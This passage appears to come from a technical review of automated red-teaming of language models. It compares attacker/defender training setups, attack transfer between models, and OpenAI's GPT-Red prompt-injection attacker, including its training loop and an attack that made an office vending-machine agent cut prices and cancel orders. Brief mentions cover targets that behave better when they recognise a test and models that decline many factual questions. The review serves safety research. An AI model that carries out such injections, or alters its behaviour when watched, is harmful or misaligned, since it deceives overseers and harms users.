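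AdvGRPO also trains adapters on a frozen base. With a 7B attacker, both roles start from the same Qwen2.5-7B, much like La Malfa and colleagues' setup. Their 7B defender lowered the attack success rate on WildJailbreak by only 14 points, from 89.7% to 75.6%, while AdvGRPO's lowered it by 54 points. The rest of the training method seems to matter at least as much as how the designer divides the weights.

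Even the figures for a single method vary between papers. For Self-RedTeam at 7B, the success rate on WildJailbreak is 48.9% in Liu and colleagues' tests, 72.6% in La Malfa and colleagues', and 41.1% in the table above. Bullwinkel and colleagues took that table's figures for the two rival methods from the AdvGame paper without rerunning them. The spread is wider than many of the differences between methods. Only figures from the same paper can be compared safely, and even then a designer should check who ran the baseline.

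With separate models, the attacker can be larger than the defender, which is impossible when they share weights. Replacing the 7B attacker with a 14B one lowered the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 31.7% to 21.2%. The defender also became more cautious, answering 88.8% of that test's harmless requests instead of 95.6%. Three runs of the full method had a standard deviation of 5.4 points on the harmful requests, so the drop of about 10 points could be partly luck.

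The attacker's head start probably matters too. When Bullwinkel and colleagues removed it, the average success rate on WildJailbreak rose from 21.8% to 32.1%, although results varied greatly between runs. They found that if both models start from scratch, the defender soon dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones. Switching roles after every training step instead of every ten made little difference on this test.

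### Whether the defender keeps up

Improvement on a fixed test doesn't show that the defender can resist the latest attacker. *SEAS* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained an attacker and a defender from Llama 3 8B over three rounds. In each round, the attacker learned to prefer successful prompts over failed ones, and the defender learned to prefer safe replies over unsafe ones. Every version of the attacker was then tested against every version of the defender. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

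| Attacker | Initial defender | Defender after round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 54.9% | 16.4% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| After round 1 | 88.2% | 59.0% | 14.6% | 7.1% |
| After round 2 | 91.3% | 90.6% | 51.5% | 24.9% |
| After round 3 | 95.2% | 97.1% | 92.9% | 74.0% |

The final defender fails 3% of the time against the initial attacker and 74% of the time against the final attacker. It had learned from the round-2 attacker's attacks, and one more round of attacker training was enough to get past most of what it had learned. These results show no sign of an equilibrium in which the defender is always safe, though training lasted only three rounds.

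The 74% may be somewhat too high. The attacker trained on labels from an automatic classifier, Llama Guard 2, so it may have learned to write prompts that lead the classifier to mislabel harmless replies as unsafe. People could check this by reading a sample of the attacks counted as successful.

Diao and colleagues had no shared-weight version, so their table can't show whether separate weights helped. The same kind of table is still a useful test for either design. A designer who uses shared weights can produce one by saving the model at intervals and giving old and new versions the attacker's instructions.

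### A learning defender or shared weights

It is easy to credit shared weights with a benefit that comes from having a defender that keeps learning, or the other way round. The methods in this section fall into three groups:

| Defender | Weights | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | separate | An attacker trained alone |
| Keeps learning | shared | Self-RedTeam |
| Keeps learning | separate | Two adapters, MAGIC, AdvGame, AdvGRPO, SEAS |

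There is no fourth group, because if the roles share weights, training the attacker also changes the defender.

Liu and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam with an attacker trained alone against a fixed defender. Self-RedTeam's attacks were 17.8% more varied by embedding distance. When GPT-4o sorted the attacks by tactic, one tactic accounted for 86.3% of those from the attacker trained alone, while no tactic exceeded 30% for Self-RedTeam.

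This large difference fits the idea that a defender that learns will force the attacker to find new attacks. But the comparison is between the first two rows of the table, which differ in both the defender and the weights, so it gives no reason to think that sharing weights makes attacks more varied.

Training the defender alongside the attacker isn't enough to keep attacks varied. AdvGRPO's defender learned throughout training, but its attacker still came to rely on a few ways of framing a request. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two techniques that encourage less predictable wording. One helped slightly but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant strategy unchanged. They suggest rewarding the attacker for new strategies instead, but haven't tested this. Liu and colleagues also found that when they removed the private reasoning from Self-RedTeam, its attacks became less varied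 than those of the attacker trained alone, even though the defender was still learning.

La Malfa and colleagues compare the second row with the third, so their comparison is closer to a test of sharing. The adapter attackers repeated fewer phrases at every model size, with Self-BLEU scores of 0.71 against 0.79 at 3B, 0.65 against 0.67 at 7B, and 0.50 against 0.55 at 14B. The measure based on meaning showed no consistent difference. Separation may therefore have made the wording a little more varied without producing more kinds of attack.

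Liu and colleagues also compared Self-RedTeam with a defender trained on a fixed set of requests. At 14B, without the added conversations, the fixed-set defender failed on 51.4% of the disguised requests in WildJailbreak, against 27.2% for Self-RedTeam. Adding the conversations to both reduced the gap, with failure rates of 50.5% and 37.2%. Training against an attacker that keeps learning seems to help, but the comparison gives no evidence that the attacker has to share the defender's weights.

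The clearest argument for sharing weights is that it saves memory. Self-RedTeam needed no more graphics memory than training the defender alone, though it took 44–48% longer. Two complete models need more memory, but two adapters on one base model need little extra, so the saving matters less than it once did. Sharing also has a drawback for a developer who plans to release the defender, because the released weights will have been trained to write attacks as well. With separate weights, the developer can release the defender and keep the attacker private.

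An experiment to settle the question would train four versions of one base model: an attacker adapter against a fixed defender, one adapter shared by both roles, a separate adapter for each role, and a separate full model for each role. All four would use the same seeds, rewards, judge and number of steps, with a limit on prompt length and at least three runs of each. Comparing the first and third versions would measure the effect of letting the defender learn, and comparing the second and third would measure how much sharing an adapter hurts performance. This is feasible at 7B, since La Malfa and colleagues needed about two and a half hours on three GPUs for 100 steps with the smaller adapters.

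## Choosing a separate attacker and its targets

An attacker with its own weights doesn't have to start from the target's base model. The designer can choose a model that is closely related to the target or unrelated to it, and either stronger or weaker. The designer must also decide whether the attacker may query the target, and whether to train the attacker and, if so, against how many targets.

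### Attacking a model of the same type

A copy of the target may have an advantage as an attacker, because a model may tend to accept the kinds of arguments it tends to write. Kour, Zwerdling and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Straightforward Methods for Automatic Conversational Red-Teaming*, tested this idea on four models that are now old. Each model attacked itself and the other three, pursuing 100 harmful goals in conversations of up to five turns. The attacker was given the goal but could choose how to open the conversation. GPT-3.5 scored each reply from 1 (least harmful) to 5. The table gives the average of each conversation's highest score.

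| Attacker | Against Llama 2 13B | Against Llama 2 70B | Against GPT-3.5 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 1.26 | 1.31 | 1.34 | 1.64 |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.29 | 1.46 | 1.40 | 1.89 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.15 | 1.28 | 1.59 | 1.92 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1.35 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 2.64 |

Mixtral was the best attacker against every target. For Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5, the second-best attacker was the target model itself. Kour and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to say that models attack their own type more effectively.

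The scores do lean that way, though. The pilot protocol's crossed formula cancels out differences in how well the models attack and how vulnerable they are. Applied to this table, it shows an advantage for attacks on the same type in all six pairs of models, averaging 0.24 points. Much of this comes from Mixtral's 2.64 against itself, but the three pairs without Mixtral still average 0.14. The six results aren't independent, since they reuse the same four self-attacks, and a gap this small on a five-point scale may not matter much in practice.

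A newer experiment suggests the opposite. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026) had eight open models write questions about 500 passages, trying to get Llama 3.1 8B and 70B to give answers that the passages didn't support. The two Llama models also served as attackers and were among the three weakest, with success rates between 1.7% and 4.2%. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, reached 10.3% and 13.0%.

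However, all the targets were Llama models, so the Llama attackers may simply be poor at writing such questions, whichever model answers them. The judgments of whether each answer was faithful were also rough. They came from a majority vote of three models, which had an F1 score of only 0.325 measured against GPT-4o's verdicts.

### How capable the attacker is

The attacker's skill has a much clearer effect. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target with four published attack methods. They first removed the attackers' safety training so that refusals wouldn't distort the results. They counted an attack on a goal as successful if any of up to 25 attempts worked.

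They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. If *a* is the attacker's score and *t* the target's, their median curve is

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × [logit(*a*) − logit(*t*)] − 0.79

where logit(*p*) = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). If both models score the same, the curve predicts a success rate of 31%. An attacker scoring 60% would succeed only 8% of the time against a target scoring 80%, and with the scores reversed the rate would be 71%.

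An attacker copied from the target starts out as capable as the target. A more capable attacker should do better, but the developer of the most capable model has no such attacker to use. The curve also implies that any attacker of fixed skill, including a person, becomes less effective as targets improve.

The curve doesn't account for how closely the attacker and target are related, and general capability doesn't fully explain attack success. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than expected from their capability scores, probably because of their safety training. Attackers' success correlated more strongly with their scores on the social science parts of MMLU-Pro than on the scientific and technical parts. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that persuasive ability matters, though a multiple-choice test doesn't measure it directly.

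In these tests, the better attackers were also harder targets. Kour and colleagues found the opposite, with a rank correlation of 0.67 between success as an attacker and vulnerability as a target. With only four models, a correlation at least that high would arise by chance one time in six. The results may also conflict because Kour and colleagues left their attackers' safety training in place, so a model with little safety training, like Mixtral, was both more willing to attack and easier to attack. Without that training, differences in attack success mostly reflect skill rather than willingness.

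Later work suggests that an attacker's willingness to attack matters a great deal. Nathanson, Matuszek and Williams (2025), in *Scaling Patterns in Adversarial Alignment*, ran about 6,000 exchanges between models with 0.6 to 120 billion parameters. Harm rose with the ratio of the attacker's size to the target's, but the correlation was 0.51, so the ratio accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between pairs. Harm was lower when attackers refused more often, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Llama 3.1 8B refused 59% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B only 0.3%. Size, training and willingness varied together, so the study can't show that making an attacker larger would by itself make it more dangerous.

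An attacker can also be willing and capable but bad at the role. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) tested four reasoning models as attackers against nine targets, using 70 harmful requests. DeepSeek-R1 drew a maximally harmful reply from at least one target for 90% of the requests, Grok 3 Mini for 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash for 71%, and Qwen3 235B for only 13%. Qwen3 often explained its strategy to the target, and sometimes confused its role and tried to prevent the attack.

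That study's headline success rate of 97% counts a request as successful if any of the 36 pairings of attacker and target succeeded. Claude 4 Sonnet gave a maximally harmful reply to only two of the 70 requests. A designer interested in one target needs that target's own result.

### Letting the attacker query the target

An attacker that can see the target's replies can correct its own mistakes. Kour and colleagues had each model attack itself. When the attacker made five attempts and could see the earlier replies, the harm score averaged 1.84. The score was 1.23 when the attack asked the question and then repeated a fixed complaint about the answer, also over five turns. Both methods gave the attacker five replies from the target, so the extra harm didn't come from the number of tries.

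OpenAI tested the same idea while developing GPT-Red, an attacker that writes prompt injections and other attacks. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) gave an untrained attacker a tool for sending drafts to the target, so that it could revise them. They compared this with the same number of independent attempts, counting a case as broken if any attempt worked. Revising drafts succeeded more often, and its advantage grew with the number of queries.

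Like OpenAI's Atlas attacker, GPT-Red often has more information about the target than an outsider could get, including the probabilities the target gave to each token. This access is useful to a developer who wants to find as many faults as possible. To estimate the risk from outsiders, a designer should give the attacker only the information and number of queries an outsider would have.

The attacker also needs a way to identify promising drafts, such as a judge model. Panfilov and colleagues found that a better judge inside the loop helped the attacker pick its best prompt but didn't improve the prompts themselves. The share of goals reached within 25 attempts stayed nearly the same. A designer who plans to check every attempt can therefore use a weaker judge in the loop and save the stronger one for the final count.

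If the attacker can't query the target while developing attacks, it can develop them on another model and then try them on the target. This seems to work better when the two models are similar. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that an attack is more likely to transfer if it works strongly on the first model and if the two models represent text in similar ways. They also trained the first model on the target's answers, using only harmless requests, and attacks developed on it then worked better against the target.

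Attacks can transfer between unrelated models. In *T-MAP* (2026), attacks found on GPT-5.2 worked best on models of the same family, such as GPT-OSS-120B, but also worked on other families. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) reports that one multi-turn attack had no notable advantage on the model it was developed on. A model related to the target is therefore a reasonable first choice for developing attacks, but the target isn't necessarily safe if those attacks fail on it.

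### What training adds

Training can give a weak model attacking skills that its general test scores don't reveal. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained only against Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. The attacker averaged an 81.5% success rate across 12 targets, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok 4. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) mentions trained attackers with only 1 billion parameters that broke much larger models.

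Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their curve may not capture such jumps. They also note that attackers trained against one target often do poorly against newer ones, so the evidence on transfer is mixed.

*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) tested a system that learns which combinations of instructions to give the attacker, and measured how well that learning transferred between Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B. After learning on Llama, the system's more aggressive version succeeded against Mistral 55.5% of the time, compared with 25.2% for WildTeaming, an existing method. After learning on Mistral, it succeeded against Llama 25.4% of the time, compared with 8.8% for WildTeaming. Training on an easy target can therefore be useful when the attacker would rarely succeed against a hard one.

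### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. OpenAI then trained it with about as much computing as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. Unlike Self-RedTeam, it doesn't share weights with its defenders. Wallace and colleagues describe a training loop with these steps:

1. The training program picks a task and one defender from a population of models. The task might be a web search, a coding job or an email request.
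2. It picks a place where an outsider could plausibly insert material, such as one search result, and gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the defender to send out private data.
3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, revises it and submits a final version.
4. Programs and language models check that the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns no reward.
5. The program inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from there.
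6. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the original task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Rewarding the defender for finishing its task discourages it from refusing everything, the useless strategy that worried La Malfa and colleagues.

The validity checks stop the attacker from winning by cheating. It can change only one tool result or a small set of unprotected files, and can't edit the user's instructions. Some tasks also limit the attack's length or require the attack to match the format of a normal result. If the attacker replaces an image, the new one must still contain the facts the defender needs for its task.

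When the attacker tries to draw out forbidden content, the checks reject attacks that already contain the content and only ask the defender to translate or reword it. They also reject conversations that no plausible user would have. OpenAI read examples and judged the checks highly effective, but it doesn't give an error rate.

### Comparisons with people and untrained models

Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with people using scenarios from a public competition in 2025, in which people had written prompt injections. They removed the human attacks and had GPT-Red and an untrained GPT-5.5 write new ones against GPT-5.1. With a single attempt, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people. It did better when it could query the defender, and GPT-Red did best. OpenAI doesn't claim that GPT-Red is better than people in general, because people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it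 would miss.

In another test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to extract data from a coding agent in ten tasks and could carry lessons from one task to the next. They made similar progress on the easy tasks, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. Each model ran three times with the same tools, so the comparison isolates the effect of training fairly well.

GPT-Red also attacked a real vending machine business run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, having the agent order a costly new item and offer it at that price, and cancelling another customer's order. This shows that GPT-Red's skill extends beyond training exercises, but the business is only one system.

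OpenAI also tested whether trained attackers produce better defenders. In smaller experiments, it trained defenders against an untrained attacker, an untrained attacker with query access, and an attacker that learned alongside the defender. The defender trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust against prompt injections from users. Later versions of that attacker also beat nearly all versions of the defender more often than earlier versions did, so the attacker kept its old skills as it learned new ones.

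### One defender or many

In preliminary experiments, OpenAI trained an attacker against a single defender, and the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI also trained attackers without updating the defender. These attackers became good mainly at beating the defender they had trained against, did worse against others, and were more likely to repeat themselves. Wallace and colleagues give no figures for either finding.

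Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured this narrowing in three training runs with one attacker and one defender, both of which kept learning. After 12 rounds, the average embedding distance between attacks with the same goal had fallen by 37–39%, while the first-attempt success rate against the original defender had risen from at most 4% to 58–85%. The attacks had also grown longer, which tends to reduce embedding distance. After adjusting for length, the fall in distance was 28–32%.

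In one run, 79% of the last successful attacks presented the request as hypothetical or fictional. In another, four kinds of attack each accounted for 17–32%. An attacker can therefore become more repetitive without relying on a single kind of attack. Tava didn't train an attacker against several defenders, so the experiment can't show whether that would have helped.

The argument for using several defenders is that no single trick is likely to beat them all. Suppose a trick always works on three defenders out of nine and never on the rest. An attacker that uses only this trick succeeds a third of the time, so it can do better by finding other attacks. But if the trick works on all nine, having nine defenders instead of one makes no difference. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend defenders that resist different kinds of attack.

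These defenders can come from the same developer. *RedTWIZ* (2025) describes a competition in which all the defenders started from the same system and developed different weaknesses as their teams changed them. It also cites a persuasion-based attack that worked 16% of the time on each of two Llama models, 42% on GPT-4o and 2% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

To see whether GPT-Red adapts to its opponent, OpenAI trained an early version against nine fixed defenders. It then tested the attacks that had worked on each defender against the other eight. Many didn't transfer well, which OpenAI takes as evidence that the attacker had learned each defender's particular weaknesses.

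That is plausible, but an attack that worked once might also fail on a second try against the same defender, because a model's responses vary. The fair baseline is how often an attack works again on its original target. OpenAI also doesn't report the same measurement for an attacker trained against a single defender, so the test shows that attacks differed between targets but not that the population caused the difference.

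### The result against GPT-5.6

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, then had GPT-Red attack it in the competition scenarios, which GPT-5.6 hadn't trained on. Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded. GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and use all its tools. The test left out the other safeguards in OpenAI's products, so a real attacker would face more obstacles.

A rate of 4% per attempt may still be high for an agent that many people attack. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeded would be 87%. Real attempts aren't independent, since some scenarios are much harder to break than others, but a company deploying an agent should still estimate how many attempts to expect.

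GPT-5.6 did less well on some other tests. OpenAI trained it on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing, along with whole datasets and one type of task. On these tests, it resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. It resisted every attack that people had written for the competition (after OpenAI corrected one grading error), but they had written those attacks against older models and couldn't adapt them to this one.

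The main limit of the 4% result is that GPT-5.6 had learned from the same attacker that tested it. *AgentRedBench* (2026) shows how this can make a defence look stronger than it is. A filter trained on attacks written by two Anthropic models missed only 0.8% of attacks by those models but 14.5% of attacks by GPT-5.4-mini. This shows that a defence needs testing against an attacker it hasn't trained on, but not that the attacker must come from a different developer, because a new Anthropic attacker might have got past the filter just as often.

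Training the same attacker further can also change the result, as it did in Diao and colleagues' experiment. OpenAI plans to keep training stronger attackers, and the next version of GPT-Red may find many more faults in GPT-5.6.

All of these results come from OpenAI, which developed both GPT-Red and the named models it attacked. Wallace and colleagues don't include an equally strong attacker from another developer. GPT-Red may have benefited from similarities between its reasoning and that of related models, or it may have missed weaknesses that an unrelated attacker would have found. The results are good evidence for the value of training and query access, but they don't test the effect of relatedness. Testing it would require an attacker from a second developer, trained with the same method and budget, and running both attackers against both companies' models.

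### Auditing tools and outside testers

Some tools test for a wider range of bad behaviour than attack success, such as deceiving the user or helping with misuse. Anthropic released one such tool, Petri, as open-source software in October 2025. The designer can use different models as the auditor, the target and the judge. The auditor, which is the attacker in this report's terms, receives short written instructions about what to investigate. It talks to the target over many turns, playing the user and making up the results of the target's tools. The judge then reads the transcript and scores it on a list of behaviours.

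The auditor needs to be convincing as well as persistent, because a target that recognises a test may behave better than usual. An auditor from the target's model family may write scenarios that look more natural to the target, but it may also miss the same situations as the developer's other tests. The judge is chosen separately, and using a copy of the target would introduce the leniency described earlier.

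Developers can also separate the attacker from the target by having another company test their models. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI reported that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy.

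The exercise showed each company how its models performed on tests it hadn't designed. But it didn't match the outside tests with in-house ones for effort or access, so it can't show how many faults an outsider finds that the developer would have missed. The developer may also have already known about a published finding.

Independent testers can examine newer models without such an agreement. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used an automated attacker against three Anthropic models. Most kinds of attack used a shared list of 7,826 harmful goals. Five judge models from five companies reviewed each apparent success, and at least four had to agree before it counted. This makes it unlikely that one company's judge decided the result, though judges from different companies can still make the same mistakes.

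The study confirmed 1,315 harmful replies from Opus 4.8, 620 from Fable 5 and 1,282 from Fable 5.1. The roughly twofold increase from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is not a reliable measure of their relative safety, because the testers switched to a different attacker model for Fable 5.1 and ran one type of attack on Fable 5 at only partial scale. A team that upgrades its attacker should also run the old one on the new target, to tell whether a higher count comes from a weaker target or a stronger attacker.
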